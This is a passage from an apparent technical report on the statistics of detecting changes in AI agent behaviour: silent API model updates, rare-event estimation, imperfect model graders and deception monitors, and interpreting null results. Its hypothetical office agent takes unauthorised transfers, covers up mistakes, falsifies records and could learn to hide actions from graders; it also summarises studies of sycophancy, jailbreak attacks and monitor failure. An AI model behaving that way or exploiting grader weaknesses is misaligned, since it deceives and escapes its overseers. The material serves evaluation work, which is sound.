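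Some errors also depend on the rate itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated Wu and Hilton's tests and found that the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. The best of the earlier extrapolation methods overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Suppose a method gives twice the true value at 1 in 10 million and ten times the true value at 1 in a billion. An intervention that reduced the true rate from the first to the second would make the behaviour 100 times rarer, but it would seem to make it only 20 times rarer.

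Changing the definition of the behaviour creates a similar problem. Liu and colleagues used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small model wrote very toxic stories, and came within 3.2% of the reference rate. When they reused the same samples with a looser definition of toxic, the estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model rarely wrote the milder stories that now counted. A company that revises its definition of a cover-up between two tests would need to choose a new altered agent and collect new samples.

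If one altered agent covers both versions well, the company can use the same outputs for both arms. It gives each output two weights, one from the old agent's probabilities and one from the new agent's. Much of the sampling error then cancels, as it does when both arms use the same jobs. If the new agent were twice as likely to produce every kind of cover-up, each cover-up's new weight would be twice its old one, and even a small sample would give a ratio of exactly two.

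The company can look for gaps in coverage with a moderate number of ordinary runs. In the example with the false 75% fall, 30,000 ordinary runs of the new agent would be far too few to measure precisely how often it falsifies records. But they would have a 91% chance of including at least one falsified record, which would show the company what its altered agent had missed. The company could also repeat the comparison with an agent altered in a different way and see whether the result changed.

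Forecasts of the worst prompt are less useful for comparisons, because extending the line magnifies small errors. In the earlier example, if luck raised the upper end of the fitted line from 0.1% to 0.2%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the most dangerous prompt for a given budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

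## Can a change in a model be detected with only a few queries?

Suppose the company rents the office agent's model from an outside provider and reaches it through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts and receive answers. The provider may retrain, compress or replace the model without telling its customers. The company can often detect that something has changed with about 20 very short queries, costing less than a tenth of a cent. It still needs thousands of trials to find out whether unauthorised actions have become more common.

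### Any change and a named change

To find out how often the agent takes unauthorised actions, the company has to give it office jobs and grade whether it took such an action. No analysis of those yes-or-no grades can detect a rise in the rate from 10% to 12% with many fewer than 3,840 trials per arm. If the company only wants to know whether the model has changed, any difference will do, so it can choose the prompt and the measurement that show a difference most clearly.

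Differences caused by retraining are easy to find because retraining usually adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This slightly alters its token probabilities on almost every prompt, including those unrelated to the training. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a copy of Llama-3 8B on programming examples. They could tell the copy from the original more than half the time by comparing the two models' continuations of Wikipedia passages.

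The choice of measurement can reduce the number of queries needed even more than the choice of prompt can. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 10% to 12%. Detecting this change by counting how often the token appears would take 3,840 responses from each version. But some providers report the logarithm of each likely token's probability, which here would rise from −2.30 to −2.12. If repeated readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, about five from each version are enough.

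### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this idea. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the model returns one token along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that outputs vary at temperature zero, so the test compares averages.

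1. Testers send the prompt ten times to the old version and ten times to the new one.
2. They average each token's log probability within each batch. If a token is missing from a response, they use the lowest log probability in that response.
3. They take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences to get a score.
4. They shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and calculate the score again, many times over.
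5. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real grouping.

The last two steps are a *permutation test*. If the model hasn't changed, the real grouping is no different from a random one, so a high score should be rare. The test works even if the readings don't follow a bell curve.

Testers also have to choose a threshold, the score above which they flag a model as changed. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of changed models flagged against the share of unchanged models flagged, at every threshold. The area under it, *ROC AUC*, is the probability that a test of a changed model scores higher than a test of an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If the scores of changed and unchanged models form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate.

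Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on up to 512 examples, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table compares their test with two alternatives.

| Method | What it compares | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
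| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to fill. The 95% intervals for the first two AUCs overlap heavily (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the lead in accuracy is uncertain, but the costs clearly differ, by a factor of more than 2,000.

An AUC averaged over large and small alterations also doesn't show how the methods differ on small ones. When the researchers removed weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 even when they removed only about one in 1,000, the smallest fraction they tried. The benchmark reached that AUC only when they removed one in 16, and model equality testing only when they removed half.

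All three methods were poor at detecting low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights only about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the researchers trained with very small steps. People who use LoRA to change a model's behaviour often take steps 40 to 100 times as large, and the resulting changes should be easier to detect.

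The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (a particular model served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so it isn't known how many of the suspected changes were real. The method also works only where the provider reports log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter.

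### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

If a provider returns only text, the company can look for a prompt on which two next tokens are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts *border inputs*. At a low temperature, the model's output on them is extremely sensitive to changes in the model.

A model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first has a score higher by g, its probability at temperature T is

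p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are tied, g is zero and p is 50% at every temperature. Suppose an update raises g to 0.01. The table shows how easily the company could detect the change from the tokens alone.

| Temperature | Probability of the first token after the update | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 628,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 66 |
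| 0.001 | 99.995% | 12 |

The last figure comes from Fisher's exact test, because the counts are too small for the usual formula.

The reason is in the *signal-to-noise ratio* of a single response, the change in p divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result. If the gap changes by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the ratio is

√(p(1 − p)) × δ/T

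At a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the ratio is δ/(2T), which grows without limit as T falls. If the tokens aren't tied, the model becomes almost certain to pick the more likely one as T falls. The square root of p(1 − p) then shrinks much faster than 1/T grows, and the ratio falls to zero. A very low temperature therefore helps only on border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues proved this for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

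Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and variation between runs make some near-ties behave like exact ones. To find them, the researchers send each of many very short prompts three times at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these border inputs 50 times for reference, and later check five of them with three new responses each.

Several prompts are necessary because, when a model is equally likely to answer a prompt with either of two tokens, three responses will all match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. With five such prompts, the chance that all three responses match on every prompt is only about one in 1,000.

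On altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers then searched 131 live endpoints with 1,000 prompts and found at least one border input on 73% of them. With 2,000 prompts, and including models that had to reason before answering, the figure rose to 78%.

They also checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another. Most of the 53 endpoints are cheap, and checking them hourly would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

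### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' method, *model equality testing*, compares full answers by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer and a new one should match about as well as two old answers do. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in 2024.

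The *rank-based uniformity test* needs only one response per prompt from the provider, but the tester must have a copy of the original model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 prompts to the provider and run each one 100 times on their own copy. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the original model, then rank the provider's answer to each prompt among their own 100. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules but usually missed models stored at 8-bit precision.

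Both tests lose power if they have to ignore harmless differences. Honest providers use different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition, and *API-TAIL* (2026) set the tests' thresholds high enough to tolerate these. At those thresholds, with 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with a different model. A new test designed for the purpose detected the main substitute in 33% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of request. Detecting any change at all takes few queries partly because the tester doesn't have to decide which changes matter.

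### What an alarm leaves unknown

An alarm doesn't show whether the office agent now takes more unauthorised actions, fewer, or the same number. A shift in token probabilities after the prompt "x" has no obvious connection with moving money between budgets. A border input also doesn't show how large the change was, because a shift of either 0.01 or 10 in the scores can turn an even split into a single answer.

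A test can flag a trivial difference. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing always flagged one endpoint serving a Mistral model, while their own test rarely did. The provider was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the flag rate for model equality testing fell from 100% to 21%.

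The size of a difference in text is only a rough guide to the difference in performance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which also measures how far hosted models deviate from a trusted copy, found little detectable association between deviation and accuracy on hard science questions.

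*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why a named behaviour needs its own test. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, one with only correct answers and another with only subtly harmful ones. Both copies have new weights, so a good test for any change should flag both. Kaplan instead tested whether the models would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than their task needed. The original model did so 95.6% of the time, the copy trained on correct answers 96.6%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 84.5%.

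That test used 180 questions (six wordings of each of 30 basic questions), each asked twice. It could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points when the model reasoned first, because nearly all the answers were acceptable to begin with. For other behaviours and settings, the smallest detectable shift was as high as 23 points.

Testers also have to choose the right behaviour to measure. In Kaplan's preliminary run, two of seven tendencies shifted clearly, but the overall score across all seven didn't change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly reports that one component of a model's bias halved over two months while another stayed the same, even though the model's version was supposedly fixed.

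Testers can use model equality testing to check for a change in a specific behaviour by comparing only whether each answer shows that behaviour. But the test then compares two rates, so it needs as many trials as any other test of yes-or-no grades.

The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that behaviour hasn't changed. Two versions may start their answers the same way and diverge later, and a test of the first token would miss this. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a permutation test to compare the meanings of whole answers. They warn that a negative result rules out only a detectable shift in meaning, as measured by their similarity score.

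Tests that use only a few queries are still useful for deciding when to run a larger one. The company could run a small test every hour and repeat its 3,840 office trials only when that test indicates a change. It would need to run the baseline trials in advance, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version by then.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company can use if it doesn't know which behaviours to test. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two versions. Another uses that description to score new answers without being told which version produced them. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personas, the method identified it in every run, though personas are probably easier to detect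 than a 2-point shift.

### When probabilities can replace sampled answers

Token probabilities can sometimes also reduce the number of queries needed to test for a named behaviour. Miller recommends them for tests in which the model answers without reasoning first. Reading the probability of the answer gives p(x) directly, which removes the randomness within each prompt.

Suppose the company could reduce each office job to a single question, such as whether to transfer the money, with "yes" or "no" as the first token of the answer. In the earlier paired example, detecting the rise from 10% to 12% took 2,117 jobs with one run per job in each arm. With the exact probabilities of "yes" and "no", it would take 198 jobs, the same number as with unlimited runs.

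This works only if the provider reports the relevant probabilities and the chosen token determines what the model does. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most likely first token often disagreed with the written answer in models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive questions that they might refuse. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), one such model put 99.5% of its probability on a single opening token. Forcing it to start with a different token barely changed how often it solved the problem, so the first token's probability was almost useless for predicting success.

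The problem is worse when a model reasons before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) scored five models on science questions by the first character they wrote. Accuracy was 70–90% when the models answered directly, but 10–20% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The models often began their reasoning with words such as "Let" or "First", which the scorer marked as wrong.

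Reading the probability at the end of the reasoning solves only part of the problem. As *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the probability of answer y to prompt x is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning z:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Each term is the probability that the model writes a given chain, multiplied by the probability that it then gives answer y. Nobody can add up all the terms, because even two plausible tokens at each of 1,000 steps would give about 10³⁰¹ chains. Testers have to sample some chains and average the probability of y after each one.

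Reading the model's probabilities saves more or less data depending on when the model settles on its answer. Suppose the agent transfers the money in 10% of runs of one job. If every chain of reasoning leaves a 10% chance of a transfer, a single reading gives the exact rate. If one chain in ten makes a transfer certain and the others rule it out, every reading is 0% or 100%, so the probabilities provide no more information than watching what the agent does.

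Switching the reasoning off would make the probabilities easy to read but could change the behaviour. Kaplan also trained a copy of the model on a mixture of 75% harmful and 25% correct medical advice. With reasoning on, this copy turned down extra resources and influence 1.2 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, so Kaplan recommends testing models both ways.

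An office agent also reads emails, calls tools and reacts to the results, so an unauthorised transfer may depend on thousands of tokens and on text that the model didn't write. To measure how often such transfers happen, the company has to run whole jobs and grade them.

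## How do grading errors change the data needed?

The company needs 3,840 trials in each arm if its grader makes no mistakes. Having people grade that many office jobs is expensive, so the company will probably use a language model, which will grade some of them incorrectly.

A grader's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a trial with the behaviour, and its *specificity* is the probability that it leaves a trial without the behaviour unflagged. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses one unauthorised action in ten and wrongly flags one clean trial in twenty, a false-positive rate of 5%.

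### Checking the flagged trials by hand

Suppose the office agent never covers up a mistake, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 1%. In 1,000 trials, the grader will flag about 10. If nobody checks them, the company might conclude that the agent covers up mistakes 1% of the time. A single flag could be a grading error, just as a correct answer on a multiple-choice test could be a lucky guess, so it doesn't prove that the behaviour exists. But somebody at the company can read the 10 flagged trials in an afternoon, and one confirmed cover-up would prove it.

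Missed cases stay hidden because nobody reads the unflagged trials. If the grader misses a random tenth of cases, a 95% chance of finding a behaviour with a 2% rate takes only slightly more trials, 165 instead of 149. If the grader always misses one kind of cover-up, though, running more trials will not reveal it. The company can read a random sample of unflagged trials, but finding no cover-ups in 300 of them would show only that the grader missed cases in less than about 1% of unflagged trials.

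Hand-checking also helps when the company wants to show that a rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the threshold for the true rate into one for the flagged rate. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a true rate of 1% produces a flagged rate of 1.89%, while an agent that never misbehaves still has a flagged rate of 1%. Distinguishing these two flagged rates with 80% power takes about 1,200 trials, even if the company knows the grader's error rates exactly. If the company reads every flagged trial and finds no real cases, 332 trials are enough.

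### Why errors shrink a shift

Let p be the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The grader flags a share s of the trials with the behaviour and a share 1 − c of the others, so the flagged rate is

f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the 1 − c cancels when the company subtracts one flagged rate from the other:

f₂ − f₁ = (s + c − 1)(p₂ − p₁)

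The observed shift is therefore the true shift multiplied by s + c − 1, which is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the behaviour. Putting the flagged rates into the usual two-proportion formula gives the number of trials needed.

| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 10% and 12% | 0.1% and 0.2% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 95% | 90% and 99% |
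| Flagged rates | 13.5% and 15.2% | 1.089% and 1.178% |
| Observed shift | 1.7 points | 0.089 points |
| Trials per arm, perfect grader | 3,840 | 23,500 |
| Trials per arm, this grader | 6,700 | 222,000 |

The grader for the rare behaviour is more accurate, yet it raises the number of trials needed more than ninefold. It shrinks the measured change by only 11%, but it produces about 11 false flags for every true one in the baseline arm, and their random variation makes the change harder to detect. Perfect sensitivity would lower the requirement only to about 182,000 trials per arm. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would lower it to about 45,500.

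### How accurate real graders are

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models built to recognise harmful responses, using 50 responses that a majority of three people judged harmful and 50 that a majority judged harmless. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, compared its grader with human labels on 500 responses. The last column of the table shows how many trials per arm each grader would need to detect the rise from 10% to 12%, if it were as accurate on office jobs as it was in these tests.

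| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of a true shift that remains | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 86% | 8,940 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 9,300 |
| HarmBench's grader | 88% | 78% | 66% | 18,600 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 90% | 40% | 30,200 |
| *SARSteer*'s grader | 98% | 86% | 85% | 9,690 |

Eiras and colleagues' percentages could easily be off by several points, because they are based on 50 responses of each kind. None of the five graders is specific enough to measure a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time.

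*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two people label 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic graders disagreed. Of the 132 that were clearly safe or clearly harmful, GPT-4o graded 103 correctly and Llama Guard 102. Both would probably do better on a random sample, which would contain fewer hard cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. The researchers attacked four models with harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and collected 6,642 responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%). Four other graders did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. But the test included only responses that the first grader had flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The results therefore don't measure the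 graders' sensitivity or specificity on ordinary output, though they do show that a flag from one grader is weak evidence of a successful attack.

### When the intervention changes the grader's errors

A grader that makes the same mistakes in both arms can hide a real shift, but it can't systematically create a false one. Grading errors are a bigger problem when the intervention changes how often the grader is wrong, because that change can look like a shift in the model's behaviour.

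Suppose the line about deadlines has no effect on unauthorised actions, which stay at 10%, but makes the agent write longer explanations. The longer text contains more that the grader can wrongly flag, so its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7%. The flagged rate then rises from 13.5% to 15.3%, an apparent increase of 1.8 points.

| Trials per arm | Chance of reporting a rise that isn't there |
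|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 6,700 | 84% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% |

More trials normally protect the company from being misled by chance. Here they make it more certain of the wrong answer, because the apparent rise comes from a real difference in how the grader scores. For rare behaviour, an increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.09% raises the measured rate as much as a doubling of the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

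Graders react to features unrelated to the behaviour being measured. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model graders gave longer answers higher scores. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false positives were refusals that also explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. An intervention that made a model explain its refusals more fully could therefore make it appear less safe.

Eiras and colleagues changed the style directly by having a model rewrite the 100 responses as stories. A human labeller gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but HarmBench's grader missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. If the true rate were 10% in both arms, the flagged rate would fall from 28.6% to 19.0% with these error rates.

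The attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had the same problem. One of them, Best-of-N, tries many random variations of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful, so it also picks up harmless responses that the grader misjudges. In one comparison it seemed the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for the share of its flagged responses that were harmless.

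Model graders can agree well with people and still create false differences. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the grades that six models gave to 860 student essays on four topics. The averages agreed fairly well with trained human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the averages differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human ratings did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic too high and another slightly too low. In simulations with yes-or-no grades, Arawjo found that a biased grader with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false alarms 37% of the time.

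### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the flagged rate gives the true rate:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It converts flagged rates of 13.5% and 15.2% back to the true rates of 10% and 12%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when s + c − 1 is zero, because the test then flags true cases and non-cases equally often.

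The correction doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, because dividing by s + c − 1 increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimated change. If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, comparing the uncorrected flagged rates is a valid test of whether anything changed, and the correction is useful only for estimating the size of the change.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of deception flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal test set, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases, and 81% of its flags were right. The 81% is the monitor's precision, which depends on how common deception was in the test set, so it can't be used as the specificity. But the false-positive rate on gpt-5-thinking's responses can't be much above 2.1%, or the monitor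 would have flagged more of them.

Suppose the monitor was equally accurate on both models, with a sensitivity of 84%. If its false-positive rate was zero, deception fell by 3.2 percentage points, a relative fall of 56%. If the rate was 2%, deception fell by 3.3 points, a relative fall of 96%. The unknown false-positive rate therefore has little effect on the estimated absolute fall but a large effect on the relative fall.

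To use the correction, the company must estimate s and c by grading some trials by hand, which adds uncertainty that more model-graded trials can't remove. With 200 randomly chosen office trials graded by hand, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.9 points even if the model grades an unlimited number of trials. Using only the 200 hand grades gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how accurate a model grader must be for the corrected rate to be more precise than the hand grades alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 93% for a behaviour with a 10% rate. By the same formula, the minimum is 99.9% for a behaviour with a 0.1% rate. None of the seven model graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough.

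The corrected rate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments made similar points, and set negative results to zero. Its false-positive rate of 3.2% came from 3 mistakes in 94 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

The correction works even if the hand-graded trials don't contain the behaviour at its usual rate. Lee and colleagues show that testers can include extra cases, as long as the grader is equally accurate on them. Testers could therefore measure s and c once and reuse them for both arms, but this can magnify a false shift.

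*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a model grader that was much worse at judging Gemma's answers scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

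### Combining hand grades with model grades

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't require an estimate of sensitivity or specificity. The company takes a random sample of trials from one arm and grades it by hand, while the model grades every trial in that arm. The estimated rate is

h + λ(G − g)

Here h is the hand-graded rate in the sample, g is the share of the sample that the model flagged, and G is the share of all trials that it flagged. The weight λ is larger when the model's grades follow the hand grades more closely.

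Suppose the hand grades give a rate of 11%, and the model flagged 14.5% of the sample but only 13.5% of all trials. The sample probably contains slightly too many bad trials, so the estimate should be below 11%. With the office grader, the best λ is about 0.65, so the company subtracts about 0.65 of the one-point difference and gets 10.3%. The company repeats the process with a separate sample in the other arm, so it doesn't matter if the grader is more lenient there.

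Arawjo gives a formula for how much the model's grades are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of grade, m hand grades combined with N model grades are as informative as

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

hand grades alone. For the office grader, ρ² is about 0.56 at a rate of 10%, so even unlimited model grades make each hand grade worth only 2.3. For the rare behaviour, ρ² is about 0.07 and each hand grade is worth 1.08.

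The next table compares the options for the two shifts in the earlier example, with 80% power and the same graders. The figures are approximate and assume that hand grades are always right.

| Method | 10% to 12%: trials per arm | Graded by hand | 0.1% to 0.2%: trials per arm | Graded by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grades only | 3,840 | 3,840 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Model grades only | 6,700 | 0 | 222,000 | 0 |
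| Model grades, every flagged trial checked by hand | 4,320 | 620 | 26,100 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured in each arm | Unlimited | 2,830 | Unlimited | 199,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | Unlimited | 1,630 | Unlimited | 20,800 |
| Every flagged trial and a random fifth of the rest checked by hand | 5,570 | 1,750 | 32,900 | 6,880 |

Checking only the flagged trials takes by far the least work, especially when the behaviour is rare. It removes false positives from both arms, so a change in the false-positive rate doesn't bias the comparison. But it assumes that the grader misses the same share of cases in each arm. If an intervention taught the agent to hide its unauthorised actions better, the grader would miss more of them, and the intervention would look like an improvement.

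The last method also protects against that. Each missed case found among the unflagged trials counts five times, because the company reads only a fifth of them. In the rare example, the arm with the old instructions would have about three cases among its unflagged trials. The company would probably find one or none of them, so the estimate is less precise than it appears in the table.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the company's choice of which trials to grade by hand doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer versions allow it to. If the company also uses the same hand grades to improve the grader's instructions, the grader will look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 hand grades per arm, which may be enough for a large effect but is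 far too few for a 2-point shift.

All these methods treat the hand grades as correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes expert ratings as the standard for judgements about safety, but people make mistakes. When OpenAI compared a fact-checking model with human fact-checkers, the two agreed 75% of the time. A review of the disagreements found that the model tended to catch more factual errors than the people did.

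### Hiding the arm from the grader

A grader may look harder for problems in a trial if it can tell that the trial used the new instructions. The company can prevent this with very little effort by removing labels, mixing the two arms in random order and using the same version of the grader for both. The people who check trials by hand should not know which arm each trial came from either.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied whether models are more deceptive when they are more confident. The researchers deleted every statement of confidence from each answer before a small model graded it for deception, so that stated confidence couldn't influence the grade.

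A grader who can't see the label can still see the length and style of the agent's output. The company could show the grader only the agent's actions, such as transfers and approvals, and leave out its explanations. That would remove the effect of longer text, but the grader might miss cases that show up only in the explanations, such as a false claim that finance had approved a transfer.

Researchers can also test whether the grader treats the arms differently. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how much a grader departs from human grades on each system's answers, and demonstrates it on simulated data. But detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 7%, enough to create the false shift in the office example, takes about 2,210 hand-graded clean trials in each arm. Even if a check on a few dozen trials finds no difference,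 the grader could still have caused the whole 2-point shift.

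## What does it mean when a study finds no significant change?

Suppose the company runs 1,000 trials in each arm. The agent takes unauthorised actions in 10.5% of trials with the old instructions and 11.5% with the new ones. The difference isn't significant, and the 95% interval for the shift runs from −1.7 to +3.7 points. The results are compatible with no change, a small fall, or a rise almost twice as large as the 2 points the company was worried about, so they don't show that the new instructions have no effect.

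### What the result leaves open

The strength of the evidence from a non-significant result depends on the minimum detectable shift. With 1,000 trials per arm, that shift is about 4 points, so the result is fairly good evidence against a 4-point rise but weak evidence against a 2-point one. Suppose the company initially thought that no change and a 2-point rise were equally likely. A non-significant result would lower the probability of the rise from 50% to 42% with 1,000 trials per arm, and to 17% with 3,840.

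After the trials, the confidence interval is a better guide than the power calculated beforehand, because it also reflects what the trials found. Some researchers recalculate the power of their test from the shift they observed. This adds no information, because the recalculated power depends only on the p-value. A result exactly on the 5% threshold always gives a power of about 50%, and a non-significant result gives less.

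*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether models give in when a user disagrees with them. Six models each judged whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or fake. In one condition they answered once, and in another the user told them they were wrong and asked them to reconsider. When the user disagreed, the share of reviews judged truthful rose for all six models, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

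The rise was significant for five models but not for GPT-4.1, which went from 92.5% to 96.5%. The 95% interval for that change runs from −1.1 to +9.1 points, though the rate could rise by only 7.5 points before reaching 100%. The result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to GPT-4.1 calling every review truthful, so it doesn't show that the model resists pressure.

Jittham reports a power of 0.42 to 0.80 for the single-model tests and above 0.99 for all six models pooled. These figures seem to be calculated from the observed shifts, since GPT-4.1's observed rise gives a power of about 0.43. A more useful figure is the shift that 200 reviews per condition can reliably detect, which is about 14 points from a rate near 50%. The average rise was only about 11 points. If every model's true rise had equalled its observed rise, about two of the six tests would still have missed it on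 average.

The pooled test is good evidence that the average rate rose, but it can't show that every model's rate did. Some of the study's figures also conflict. It reports a pooled rise of 12.8 points, but the six models' rises average 11.2. Its counts of changed answers imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but it reports a fall of 6.3.

### Choosing a tolerable margin first

To claim that nothing important has changed, the company needs a different test. It first chooses a *margin*, the smallest shift it would consider unacceptable. It then assumes the true shift is at least that large unless the data show otherwise, as evaluators do when they test whether a capability is rarer than a threshold.

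An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall as large as the margin. The usual method runs a one-sided test in each direction, each with a 5% risk of error. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the data rule out a change for the worse that large. The company needs a non-inferiority test because it would welcome a fall in unauthorised actions.

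In these tests, a false alarm means declaring a change harmless when the shift is as large as the margin. If the true shift is zero, the number of trials per arm for an equivalence test is

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

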